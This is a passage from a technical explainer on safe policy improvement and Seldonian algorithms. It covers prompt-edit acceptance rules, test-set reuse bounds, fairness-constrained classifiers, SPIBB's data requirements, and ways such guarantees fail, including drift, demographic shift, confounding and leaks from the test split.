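The current prompt is a poor reference because it falls along with category 1. The other two references stop the decline, but the average then improves less than it could. If category 2 matters as much as category 1 and neither is a safety requirement, the first row may well be the best outcome.

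Real scores are estimates. Suppose every estimate is within ε of the true score. With the starting prompt as reference, the limit on the loss follows in three steps:

1. The starting prompt's estimate is at most ε below its true score.
2. An accepted prompt's estimate is at most η below the starting prompt's estimate.
3. The accepted prompt's true score is at most ε below its own estimate.

Therefore, no category can end up more than η + 2ε below its starting level, however many edits the rule accepts. With η = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.15. The same reasoning limits the loss from the best level when the reference is the record. If the reference is the current prompt, each accepted edit can add a new loss.

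This requirement is weaker than a Seldonian safety test, which would compare a lower confidence bound with the reference. Both approaches use a fixed baseline. Hamm and Zhang point out that Seldonian algorithms give a guarantee for the policy returned by a single step, while their own theorem covers every category and every prompt used during the run.

#### One test set for the whole run

TAME can draw fresh test items for each decision or reuse a hidden set that releases only the accept or reject result. Its reuse theorem counts histories as REUSE does, but applies to the estimate for every category instead of a single average. With n items in each of K categories, at most T decisions and k acceptances, and m prompts scored at each decision, every estimate is within

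ε = √( [ k ln(T + 1) + ln(2KmT/δ) ] / 2n )

of the true score with probability at least 1 − δ. After k acceptances, the user has to replace the set. Each acceptance adds ln(T + 1) to the numerator because it could have come at any of the T decisions. A rejection adds nothing further, since the dates of the acceptances already determine the whole history.

For example, a run might have six categories, 50 decisions, two prompts per decision, five acceptances and δ = 0.05. Keeping every estimate within 0.05 then takes about 6,000 items per category if the items are reused. If each decision uses fresh items, it takes about 2,000 per category for each decision, or 100,000 per category over the run.

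Hamm and Zhang also measured the effect of letting the editing model see a small test set. When a loop made 100 decisions on a set with 10 items per category, the set overstated the final gain by 0.068 if the model could see the items and by 0.046 if it couldn't. Hiding the items didn't remove the overstatement because the loop was still choosing among many prompts on the same few items. With 40 items per category, the overstatement was about 0.01 either way, so in this experiment the size of the set mattered more than hiding it.

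#### Losses that the final prompt does not show

Hamm and Zhang's main experiment used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, both to write the prompts and to solve six kinds of arithmetic and geometry problems. They ran each rule 15 times, with 50 decisions per run. They counted a category as lost if any adopted prompt scored more than 0.2 below the starting prompt in that category.

| Rule | Runs with a lost category | Average gain |
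|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher average | 7 of 15 | 0.44 |
| Require a margin on the average | 6 of 15 | 0.40 |
| Also check categories against the current prompt | 0 of 15 | 0.34 |
| Also check categories against the starting prompt | 0 of 15 | 0.37 |
| Also check categories against the record | 0 of 15 | 0.34 |

The two rules without a reference lost a category in 13 of 30 runs, while the rules with a fixed or best-so-far reference lost one in none of 30. In one of the 13 runs, a single edit raised the average from 0.39 to 0.61 while the geometry score fell from 0.29 to 0.08. Later edits repaired the damage in all 13, so anyone who checked only the final prompts would have missed it. The temporary damage doesn't matter to a developer who will use only the last version, but if the system had been updating while people used it, they would have used the broken version.

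These runs show the value of checking each category, but they don't show the danger of using the current prompt as the reference, because about four accepted edits per run were too few for losses to build up. That danger appeared in simulations with 300 decisions per run. When edits that helped one category often hurt others, checking against the current version lost a category in 20% to 58% of runs, compared with under 1% when checking against the start or the record.

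Both sets of results come from smaller samples and margins than the theorems require. When Hamm and Zhang enforced the theorems' conditions in simulation, none of 608,743 accepted edits lowered the true average. But with 100 fresh items per category, the required margin was so large that the rule accepted only one edit in 18,000 runs.

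## What the guarantee costs in data

A Seldonian algorithm needs enough data to find a good candidate policy, and then more data to show that the candidate is good. In the experiments below, algorithms needed anywhere from 50 trajectories to about 300,000 records before they returned a solution. Episode length, the size of the gain and the choice of bound explain most of the difference. Some other methods don't use a held-out test, but they need even more data for their guarantees.

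### Three problems from 2015

In their 2015 paper on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues tried the procedure on three problems at δ = 0.05:

- In the *gridworld*, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid from corner to corner and loses a point at every step. Episodes last at most ten steps, and the initial policy is decent but leaves room for improvement.
- *Mountain car* is the hill-climbing problem described earlier.
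- In *digital marketing*, the policy chooses which advertisement each visitor sees.

The researchers measured a policy's true performance by running it between 10,000 and 100,000 times in simulation. Even the marketing problem used a simulator built from a company's data.

The five-line procedure was run on mountain car with logs of 50, 200, 900 and 5,000 trajectories, 100 times for each size. With the truncated bound, it never accepted a new policy from 50 trajectories, but it did from 900. Cross-validation reduced that number to 400, with 80 trajectories for the search and 320 for the test. The t-test needed less data than the truncated bound, and the BCa bootstrap needed the least. With 5,000 trajectories, the procedure went directly to an optimal policy under all three bounds.

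After 200 mountain car trajectories, the single-run procedure with the t-test or the bootstrap reached an average performance of about 0.6, while Daedalus2, which repeats the procedure, reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Daedalus2 collects its later trajectories with better policies, so the next candidate differs less from the policies that produced the data and the importance weights vary less.

With the bootstrap, Daedalus2 found improvements after as few as 50 trajectories. That leaves 40 for the test, which is very few for an approximate bound. A user who needs the exact guarantee should plan for 400 trajectories instead.

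The low error rates reported earlier are reassuring, but the evidence is weaker for the marketing problem, which was run only ten times, than for gridworld and mountain car, which were run 100 times each. Ten runs without an error are still compatible with errors in about a quarter of all runs. The initial policies also left room for improvement, so the search probably proposed few policies worse than the baseline.

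### Predicting grades under five definitions of fairness

The 2019 framework also covers classifiers, where each record is a single prediction and no importance weights are needed. Thomas and colleagues used the entrance exam scores of the 43,303 Brazilian students to predict whether each student's grade average would reach 3.0. The classifiers did not see a student's gender, but had to treat men and women similarly under one of five definitions:

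| Definition | What has to be similar for men and women | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Share of students predicted to do well | Smaller share at least 80% of the larger |
| Demographic parity | Share of students predicted to do well | 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | Share of good students whom the classifier misses | 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | Share of weaker students predicted to do well | 0.2 |
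| Equalized odds | Both of these error rates | 0.35 |

The researchers ran 250 trials for each amount of data. In each trial they drew a training set, ran every algorithm on it, and measured fairness on a larger set of other students. They compared a Seldonian classifier that used Hoeffding's inequality and a quasi-Seldonian classifier against standard methods such as logistic regression, and against two methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints.

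Both Seldonian classifiers kept their failure rates below 5% for every fairness definition and every amount of data. The standard methods typically returned unfair classifiers however much data they were given. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints each violated at least one definition, and on small data sets they often violated even the definitions they were built to enforce.

Because of the guarantee, the Seldonian classifiers rarely returned a solution when data were scarce, and they were sometimes less accurate. With enough data, they consistently returned fair solutions about as accurate as the best alternatives, many of which were unfair.

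The comparison of failure rates somewhat favors the Seldonian algorithms, because they could return NSF, which never counts as a failure, while the other methods always had to return a classifier. Fairlearn's code also lacked three of the fairness definitions, so it had to enforce equalized odds instead. Still, neither of the other methods limits the probability of returning an unfair classifier, so the Seldonian algorithms offer an added protection to users who can accept a refusal.

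The tolerance largely determines how much data such a constraint needs. Suppose half the test split is women, a classifier predicts success for about half of each group, and the estimated gap is 0.05 against a limit of 0.15. If the algorithm bounds each group's rate separately, as these classifiers did, the candidate just passes with about 1,750 test records under Hoeffding's inequality and about 1,000 under a normal approximation. Tightening the limit to 0.10 halves the margin between the estimated gap and the limit, which quadruples both numbers. Equal opportunity needs more records for the same precision because it uses only the records of students who actually did well.

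The choice of bound mattered far more in a regression problem from the same paper. The researchers generated artificial job applicants and limited the difference between two groups' average prediction errors to 0.1. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm returned a solution more than half the time once it had about 10,000 records, while the strict version needed about 300,000. Hoeffding's margin depends on the largest possible error, and most errors are much smaller than that. Yes-or-no predictions vary nearly as much as their range allows, so the strict bound wastes much less data on them.

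The quasi-Seldonian regression algorithm returned a solution every time it was run on the real grades. Each run left out a different one of the 43,303 students and trained on the rest, so this shows only that a dataset of that size was ample.

### A benchmark with abstention

Sawarni and colleagues compared their abstaining algorithm with two versions of the 2015 method, one using a t-test and one using a bound valid for any sample size. They also included a simpler method that tests only the policy with the highest estimate on the training split.

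In the simulations, each person has five features drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The treatment changes the outcome by 2(X₁ + X₂ − 1), so it helps people whose first two features add up to more than 1 and harms the rest. Treating only the people it helps raises the average outcome by a third of a point compared with treating nobody. The logs held between 200 and 5,000 people, each with a treatment probability between 0.1 and 0.9, which limits the importance weights to 10. One set of experiments varied the noise in the outcomes, and another varied how far the baseline fell short of the best policy.

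The abstaining algorithm first finds the policy with the highest estimate on half of the training split. It then collects the policies whose estimates are nearly as high, and considers abstaining wherever one of them disagrees with the first. It uses the other half to choose among these options. Abstaining earns a small bonus p in the training objective. Sawarni and colleagues prove that the shortfall against the best policy that never abstains, counting the bonus as reward, shrinks in proportion to 1/(pn). Without the bonus, it generally shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the data halves it instead of quartering it.

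The abstaining algorithm kept harmful changes within the permitted 5%. With 1,000 or more people, it found improvements most often, and the policies it returned had the largest average gain, whatever the gap between the baseline and the best policy. It still found improvements most often as the noise grew.

With 500 or fewer, testing a single policy worked better, partly because the abstaining algorithm tests five candidates at δ/5 each. At δ = 0.05, this stricter level means a candidate needs about 60% more test data to have the same 80% chance of passing.

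This is good evidence that the standard candidate search wastes data when each trajectory has one decision. But the artificial problem suits abstention, because the treatment effect passes smoothly through zero and the choice hardly matters for many people. The advantage would be smaller if the treatment clearly helped or harmed nearly everyone.

### Bounding the model instead of testing the policy

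Another family of methods uses the whole log to choose the new policy and has no held-out test. These methods assume the environment has a finite number of situations, called *states*, and that the next state depends only on the current state and action. They count how often each next state followed each action and use these frequencies as a model of the environment.

A confidence bound on the model can replace the test split. For every state s and action a, an error limit e(s,a) bounds how far the true next-state probabilities are from the observed frequencies. All the limits hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so they apply to any policy the search finds, even though the search used the same data. This resembles testing every policy on all the data, but the union bound is over states and actions instead of policies.

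Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, look for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain over the baseline policy π_B:

max over π of min over ξ of [ ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ]

Here ξ ranges over all the models within the error limits, and ρ(π, ξ) is the performance of π if ξ is the true model. The baseline policy has a gain of zero, so the best guaranteed gain is never negative. The method needs no separate NSF answer because it can always return the baseline policy.

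The formula evaluates both policies in the same model, much as the paired test evaluates both on the same records. A more cautious test compares the new policy's worst case with the old policy's best case. Petrik and colleagues point out that when the error limits are large, even the old policy may fail this test when compared with itself.

Their formula sometimes gives a higher score to a random mixture of policy changes than to any single change. Suppose two models fit the logged data. One change gains 1 point under the first model and nothing under the second, and another does the reverse. Neither change alone guarantees a gain, but choosing one of them at random with equal probability guarantees an expected gain of half a point.

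Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Their practical version treats the model as exact for the actions that the baseline policy takes. This is reasonable when the baseline policy always takes the same action in a given state, because the log then contains plenty of examples of that action. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* objects that if the baseline policy takes every action some of the time, the practical version treats the whole model as exact and is no safer than ordinary learning.

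The same paper tested a simpler robust method, which maximises worst-case performance and then checks the result against the baseline. On a grid with only 25 states, this method returned the baseline policy when the log held fewer than 50,000 trajectories.

### What SPIBB guarantees

SPIBB, introduced earlier, is easier to compute. Let N be the number of examples of an action that the log must contain in a given state before SPIBB may change the action's probability there. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's performance is then at most ζ below the old one's, where

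ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) × √( (2/N) × ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ) − (estimated gain)

V is the largest possible size of a return, γ is the discount factor, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The estimated gain is the improvement measured in the fitted model. To guarantee no loss, that gain must be at least as large as the first term.

In the 25-state grid with four actions, V = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, the first term is about 179 when N = 10, a typical value in the experiments. Performance lies between −1 and 1, so the guarantee rules out no possible result. Reducing the first term to 0.1 would take about 32 million examples, in each state, of every action whose probability SPIBB is to change. In practice, users therefore tune N, and the evidence that SPIBB is safe comes from experiments, not the theorem.

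#### Tighter bounds

In problems with many states, the term 2^|S| adds most to the amount of data required. It appears because the bound has to cover every possible set of next states. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, remove it by turning each transition into a chain of yes-or-no questions, which ask whether the agent moved to the first state, if not, whether it moved to the second, and so on. Each question has two answers, so the bound has to cover 2² sets instead of 2^|S|. The number of questions grows to at most about |S|²|A|, and the logarithm becomes ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ).

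The chain appears only in the proof, so the original log and algorithm don't change. Another version replaces the general bound with an interval from the beta distribution, which is tighter when there are only two possible outcomes. The table shows how many examples of each action the formulas require in each state for a first term of 0.1, with the same settings as above.

| States | Original SPIBB bound | Yes-or-no bound | Yes-or-no bound with beta interval |
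|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 million | 17 million | 12 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million | 16 million |
| 1,000 | 900 million | 27 million | 22 million |

The new bounds are an advance because they barely grow with the number of states, but Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of data required is still infeasible. Long horizons account for much of the remaining requirement, which is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)². Even with γ = 0.5, when only the next few steps matter, the yes-or-no bound would require about 210,000 examples per action for 100 states.

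#### Several constraints

Wienhöft and colleagues also cite a 2021 extension of safe policy improvement to multiple objectives by Satija and colleagues. In principle, extra constraints should require little extra data in a SPIBB-type method, because the same transition model is used to estimate every return. For each state and action, the bound already covers 2^|S| sets of next states, and a complaints score would add only a few more estimates. However, requiring the new policy to match the old one on every score allows fewer changes, so the gain may be smaller.

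### How SPIBB performs in practice

The main benchmark in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* used the 25-state grid. The agent moves in the chosen direction 75% of the time and otherwise slips in another direction. The baseline policy performed at 0.4 and the best possible policy at 0.6. For each amount of data, from 10 to 10,000 trajectories, the researchers generated 100,000 logs and recorded the average result across all runs and across the worst 1%.

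Ordinary learning on the fitted model improved on the baseline on average but often produced terrible policies, even from large logs. The baseline policy took some actions so rarely that the log held only one or two examples of them, and a lucky one made a bad action look excellent. SPIBB keeps the baseline's probabilities for these rare actions. Its worst runs stayed at or above the baseline, with a slight exception for low values of N and logs of ten trajectories.

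A variant of SPIBB can also lower the probability of a rarely tried action that looks bad, but can never raise it. In this benchmark, the variant was safer and performed better than the original, although the proof doesn't cover the variant.

The 2015 method, with a t-test, was nearly safe but remained well short of the best policy. However, the benchmark used the test split to choose among mixtures instead of using the 2015 candidate search. It also used a permitted failure rate of 90%, because that gave the best compromise between average and worst results. At a permitted rate of 5% (δ = 0.05), the method would have returned a new policy less often, so SPIBB's advantage in average performance would probably have been larger. But the user would have had a meaningful limit on the failure rate, which SPIBB with a small N does not provide.

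On randomly generated problems, results depended heavily on the quality of the baseline policy. When it was poor, ordinary learning did best and was also safe, while SPIBB was too cautious with small logs. Only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in their worst runs when the baseline was already close to optimal.

SPIBB's theory also assumes that the baseline policy produced the log. When a random policy produced it instead, SPIBB still beat its competitors, but it was not completely safe when the log had 20 or fewer trajectories and N was 10 or less.

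The researchers also applied SPIBB to a simulated helicopter with continuous positions and speeds, where no state repeats exactly. They therefore replaced the counts with a measure of how many similar situations the log contained, and used a neural network to learn the policy. The finite-state guarantee does not cover this version. With 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps, an ordinary neural-network learner did worse than the baseline policy on average. SPIBB did better than the baseline on average, and with N of at least 8 it also did better in the worst tenth of runs.

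Wienhöft and colleagues tested their bounds on the same grid and on two other problems, one with 376 states. They picked a value of N for the original method, calculated the ζ it implied, and found the smaller N that gives the same ζ under the new bounds. On the grid, the version with the beta interval needed about half as much data to start improving on the baseline. But the values of ζ in these experiments were too large to guarantee anything, so the results mainly show that a smaller N worked well on these problems.

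*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one and reports better safety and average performance than SPIBB at N = 10. Wienhöft and colleagues note that later work found the method's guarantee depends on an assumption that rarely holds.

#### Why a model can need so little data in practice

A model lets the analyst learn from single steps instead of whole trajectories. In the version of the help pages with ten questions per visit, "always A" needs about 106,000 test visits to pass the paired test. With 20 questions, it would need about 106 million, because visits that match the new policy at every step become a thousand times rarer.

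Suppose the company knows that the version shown for one question does not affect the others. It can then estimate the gain for each question separately and average the ten estimates. A normal approximation, which is rough for so few visits, suggests that "always A" would just pass with about 13 visits. If the assumption is false, for example because a confusing answer to question 3 makes visitors give up on question 4, the estimate can be wrong no matter how large the log is.

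Analysts who use a model can therefore make estimates from little data, but they need much more to prove a guarantee. The figure of 13 visits depends on an assumption about how the questions relate, while SPIBB's theorem has to allow for the worst combination of errors in every state.

### Which approach suits which problem

The held-out test is practical when each trajectory has a single decision, and the amount of data it needs depends mostly on the size of the expected gain. The table shows how many test visits give an 80% chance of passing the paired test at δ = 0.05. It uses the earlier example of one-question help pages and assumes that A and B together average a 50% success rate.

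| True gain | Normal approximation | Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 300 | about 920 |
| 0.05 | about 1,200 | about 3,700 |
| 0.02 | about 7,700 | about 23,000 |
| 0.01 | about 31,000 | about 93,000 |

A website with a million visits a month has enough data for the last row with an exact bound. A clinic with 500 patients can at best verify a large gain, and its best chance is probably a candidate policy that changes the treatment of the few patients for whom the evidence is clearest.

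When episodes are longer, how close the candidate is to the old policy matters more than how large its gain is, as the mixtures in the ten-question example showed. A company that keeps collecting data can reach a larger improvement through several small ones. The mountain car results suggest that this also uses the data better than a single run.

SPIBB is attractive when episodes are long, the new policy differs a lot from the old one, and the environment has perhaps a few hundred states that recur often. The user has to accept empirical evidence for its safety. The user can still test SPIBB's policy on any unused part of the log, but that test has the usual difficulty with long episodes and large policy changes.

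| Episodes | Candidate | States | Suitable approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or a few steps | Any | Any number | Held-out test |
| Long | Close to the old policy | Any number | Held-out test, repeated as data arrive |
| Long | Very different | Few, with many examples of each | SPIBB, without a useful guarantee at realistic data sizes |
| Long | Very different | Many or continuous | A smaller change, or a cautious live trial |

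A live trial avoids importance weights. If the company sent some visitors to "always A" and the others to the current policy, a normal approximation suggests that about 13 visits under each would be enough for the ten-question version to just pass, compared with 106,000 from the log. A live trial is therefore the better choice for a help page. Using only the log makes sense when even a handful of bad episodes would be unacceptable, as with insulin doses. In those cases the user also has the most reason to use an exact bound, even though it needs more data.

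## How the guarantee fails in practice

More data narrows the margin for chance, but it doesn't correct a false assumption. It can even make failure more likely, because a narrow margin may not cover a small bias that a wide one would. Earlier sections covered skewed data, which can break the t-test, and repeated tests on one test split. The procedure also assumes that the future resembles the log, the log is accurate, the test split stays separate and the constraint measures the right thing.

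### Conditions that drift

Suppose the help-page company's test split covers ten months, with 100 visits from each. Version A solves 70% of problems in the first month, but its success rate falls by two percentage points a month as its instructions go out of date. Version B stays at 50%. Over the ten months, "always A" beats the coin toss by 0.055 on average and passes the paired test about 75% of the time. By month 12, A solves only 48% of problems, so the new policy is worse than the old one. If A had been improving instead, the test would have underestimated its later success rate.

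In their 2015 paper on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues note that companies often retrain advertising policies every day to limit this problem.

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, replace the average over the log with a forecast. Their algorithm, SPIN, keeps the split and the single candidate but changes the safety test:

1. For each past episode in the test split, estimate by importance sampling how the candidate would have performed.
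2. Fit a curve to these estimates over time, and extend it to the future episode of interest.
3. Flip the sign of each fitting error at random, add the errors back to the curve and fit it again. Many repetitions show how uncertain the forecast is. Statisticians call this the *wild bootstrap*.
4. Do the same for the current policy, and compare the two forecasts with the two-bound test from the diabetes simulation.

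A simplified version for the help pages fits a straight line to the ten monthly estimates of the gain and extends it to month 12. "Always A" then passes the test only about 3% of the time. But the margin is about two and a half times as wide as before, so if nothing were changing, the company would need about six times as much data to verify the same gain.

Chandak and colleagues assume that each policy's performance follows a smooth curve of a known type. Assuming only that the environment changes slowly isn't enough. With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, shifting the next-state probabilities by a total of 0.01 could change performance by up to 3.8 from one episode to the next, on a scale from −20 to 20. They suggest checking the curve with a goodness-of-fit test. Even if the curve fits, the stated confidence is exact only as the log's length approaches infinity, and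 a sudden break, such as damage to a robot, can invalidate the forecast.

SPIN was tested on a simulated recommendation system in which users' interests changed with the seasons. The table shows how often each method chose a policy worse than the existing safe one when the permitted failure rate was 5%.

| Method | No drift | Slow drift | Medium drift | Fast drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
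| Safety test that ignores drift | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The ordinary safety test failed most often when drift was slow. Fast drift made the estimates vary so much that the test usually left the policy unchanged, but slow drift left the bounds narrow and wrong. A company therefore can't assume that gradual change in its environment makes the procedure safe. SPIN kept the failure rate close to 5%, though slightly above it when drift was faster. It also reused old test data, but Chandak and colleagues consider this a much smaller source of error than ignoring drift.

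In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) use seasonal patterns instead. To predict a policy's value next December, for example, they give extra weight to records from past Decembers and use a model of the rewards to adjust for other changes. They argue that forecasts from a simple regression on time, like those SPIN builds on, can be badly biased. Their method estimates a policy's value but doesn't test whether the policy is safe. The estimate's accuracy depends on which parts of the calendar the method uses, and they describe a way to choose these from the data.

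#### Changes that the policy causes

SPIN assumes that outside causes change the environment, but a policy can change it too. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, describe a robot that earns 8 points a day by walking to its task or 10 by running. Running wears out the motors, which lowers the later returns from both. Suppose each day of running cuts all later returns by 1%. Running every day then earns a higher total than walking every day for up to 47 days, and a lower total over longer periods. A method that treats the wear as an outside event will recommend running every day, because running still earns more than walking on any given day.

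The OPEN algorithm estimates how a policy's performance would change from day to day if a robot followed that policy. It assumes that performance can change but the way it changes stays fixed. OPEN's output is a prediction, so a company would still need a valid bound on it.

### A different mix of people

The guarantee can fail when the mix of visitors changes, even if each policy works as well as before for each kind of visitor. Suppose A solves 60% of new visitors' problems and B solves 40%, but for returning visitors A solves 45% and B solves 55%. In the log, 70% of visitors are new, so "always A" gains 0.055 over the coin toss. If the share of new visitors later falls below a third, "always A" becomes worse than the coin toss.

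Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, extend the Seldonian safety test to this problem with a family of algorithms called Shifty. They assume that only the groups' shares change, while each group's members stay the same in every other way. Each test record then gets the weight

(its group's share after deployment) / (its group's share in the log)

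where both shares are among the records that the constraint covers. If the user knows the future shares, the algorithm computes an ordinary confidence bound from the weighted records. If not, the user gives a range for each share, and the candidate has to pass for the worst mix in those ranges.

Allowing for a range of visitor mixes can require much more test data. If the help-page company allows for anything from 40% to 80% new visitors, the worst case is 40%, where the gain is only 0.01. In that case, new visitors' records get a weight of 0.57 and returning visitors' records get a weight of 2. "Always A" would need about 19,000 test visits to just pass, compared with about 450 if the company assumes that the mix won't change.

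Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on classifiers. One experiment used US census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, with limits on unfairness between black and white people, while the proportions of men and women changed. Models from earlier methods sometimes broke the fairness limits after the shift, but Shifty's did not. Giguere and colleagues also reported no loss of accuracy when there was enough data. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the experiments and confirmed the fairness result, but could not confirm the accuracy result.

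A later comparison found a large loss of accuracy. In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) trained income classifiers on Californians and tested them in 11 other states. With a tolerance of 0.01, Shifty's average gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions was 0.006, but its accuracy was 65%, compared with 75% for a classifier without constraints. However, Shifty was the only method with an average gap below the tolerance, and the others were more accurate partly because they didn't meet it. On two other data sets, Shifty returned no solution in up to five of ten runs at some tolerances.

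Shifty's guarantee fails if the user's ranges are wrong or if people within a group change. Some constraints still hold after certain changes within a group. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers the case where a condition becomes more common in one group, but the features of people with the condition, and of people without it, are distributed as before. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones in each of two groups. If 20% of each group is ill, it flags 24% of each group. If illness in one group rises to 40%, it flags 38% of that group. The error rates are still equal across the groups, so a constraint on error rates still holds, but a constraint on the share flagged may not.

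For other shifts, a user can estimate the possible damage. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) derives an upper bound on how much unfairness can grow if the population changes by no more than a stated amount. It illustrates the risk with income classifiers trained on 2014 data from US states and reused in 2018.

### Wrong action probabilities

Importance weights are accurate only if the action probabilities in the log are accurate. If the recorded probability of an action is too low, its weight is too high and the test overrates policies that favour it. If the recorded probability is too high, the test underrates those policies.

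Even a small error in the logged probabilities can make a policy pass the test far too often. Suppose both pages solve half of all problems, so "always A" is exactly as good as the coin toss. The log records a probability of 0.5 for each page, but a caching fault means that visitors see A 52% of the time. With 1,000 visits, "always A" then passes the paired test about 23% of the time instead of 5%. With 10,000 visits it passes about 88% of the time, because the bias stays at 0.02 while the margin shrinks.

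The average importance weight is a simple check because its expected value is 1. Here it would be 1.04. With 10,000 visits, that is four standard errors too high and easy to notice, but with 1,000 it could well be chance. The analyst should also check the average for each kind of visitor, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the overall average. For long episodes, checking each step separately is better, because the product of many ratios varies too much for its average to be informative.

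The best remedy is for the system to record each probability when it makes the decision. If it didn't, the analyst can estimate the probabilities from the logged choices. This works well for a choice between two pages, but less well when there are many rare situations. Chandak and colleagues warn that estimated probabilities can introduce bias and lead to more violations of the safety constraint.

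### Hidden causes

Human decision-makers often know things that aren't in the log. For example, a doctor may notice that a patient looks frail and choose a gentler drug. If frailty also affects recovery, the gentler drug will look worse in the log than it is.

Suppose support staff, instead of a coin, choose the help page. Half of the problems are easy and get solved 80% of the time with either page. The other half are hard and get solved 20% of the time. Staff recognise the difference and show A for 75% of easy problems and 25% of hard ones, but the log doesn't record difficulty. The pages are equally good, and each appears in half of the visits. Yet the estimated performance of "always A" is

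2 × (0.5 × 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.65

when the truth is 0.5. The average weight is exactly 1, so the check above finds nothing wrong. With 1,000 visits, the candidate passes nearly every time.

An analyst can't detect this problem from the log alone, but can ask how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the result. A common approach assumes that hidden information changes the odds of an action by at most a factor Γ, then finds the worst performance consistent with the log. In the example, the apparent improvement disappears once Γ reaches about 1.9. The staff's knowledge actually changes the odds by a factor of 3. For Γ = 3 the worst case is 0.43, so a test that used this worst case would reject the candidate. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives such limits for the improvement over an existing policy. The analyst still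 has to choose Γ and can't tell from the data whether it is large enough.

The worst case becomes very pessimistic if hidden causes can affect every step of a long episode. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) therefore assume that hidden causes affect only one decision. In simulations of sepsis treatment and of support for autistic children, their worst-case bounds gave useful assurance about some policies and showed that other results were unreliable.

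Hidden causes also affect which candidate to propose. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) proves that, under its worst-case criterion, the best unrestricted policy keeps the current decision for any person whose range of possible treatment effects includes zero. The company can avoid the problem altogether by randomising the choice of page for a while.

### Actions missing from the log

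If the old policy never took some action, the data don't show what that action does. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) points out that this is common in systems with many possible actions, such as film recommendations, and that standard learning algorithms can fail catastrophically as a result.

For a single decision, the expected importance-weighted return is

ρ(new) − Σ π_new(a) × (expected return of a)

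where the sum runs over the actions missing from the log. As *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) also shows, the size of the bias is the expected reward from those actions. As noted earlier, this error is cautious when returns cannot be negative. But the same formula applies to a cost, and an estimate of harm that is too low is dangerous.

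Suppose a candidate policy shows page A to 70% of visitors and page C, which the company has never used, to the other 30%. A solves 60% of problems and draws complaints on 2% of visits. C would solve 50% and draw complaints on 20%.

| Measure | True value | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of problems solved | 57% | 42% |
| Share of visits with a complaint | 7.4% | 1.4% |

A test that compares the success rate with a baseline of 50% would reject this candidate. A test that checks only that the complaint rate is at most 5% would nearly always accept it, because the estimate treats every visit to page C as free of complaints.

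The "mirroring trick" from the section on the safety test also solves this problem. If the company weights the visits *without* a complaint, the missing visits count as complaints. The estimated share without a complaint is 0.7 × 0.98, or 69%, so the estimated complaint rate is 31% and the candidate fails. The general rule is to score outcomes so that zero is the worst possible value.

The average weight would also reveal the gap, since here it is 0.7 instead of 1. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* suggests restricting the new policy to actions that the old one sometimes took. The company would then have to try page C on a few visitors before the search could use it.

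### Leaks from the test split

The candidate policy can depend on the test split even if the search never uses that split. For example, before the log is split, a data team might add a column showing which page has worked better in each visitor's country. That column summarizes outcomes from the test split too, though it looks like background information.

Suppose the pages are equally good in every country and the 1,000 visits come evenly from 20 countries. A search that follows the new column picks a policy that shows each country the page that appears better there. This policy is no improvement, but it passes a test on 800 of those visits about 98% of the time. If the team had computed the column from the training split alone, the chosen policy would have passed about 5% of the time.

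Other leaks work in similar ways:

- An analyst rescales returns by the largest value in the test split. Hoeffding's inequality then uses a range that may be too small.
- A reward model learns from the test records and then scores them. It can repeat their lucky outcomes, so the scores are no longer independent evidence. Learned cost models also make errors of their own, which the next section covers.
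- One person uses two accounts, and the random split puts one in each part.
- An analyst computes three bounds and reports the one that passes, which amounts to running three tests.

All of these except the rescaling make unacceptable candidates more likely to pass the test, and the rescaling can too. If a flexible search produces a candidate that does almost as well on the test split as on the training split, but much worse in use, a leak is a likely explanation.

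*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) divides the data four ways to avoid such leaks, so the records used for the guarantee are independent of those used to train the component under test. A simpler rule is to split the raw log first, then fit every column, scale and model on the training split alone.

Off-policy safety tests can also be sensitive to corrupted records, especially when a few records have very large weights.

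### Measures that miss the real aim

Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. In their diabetes simulation, for instance, the constraint covered only low blood sugar.

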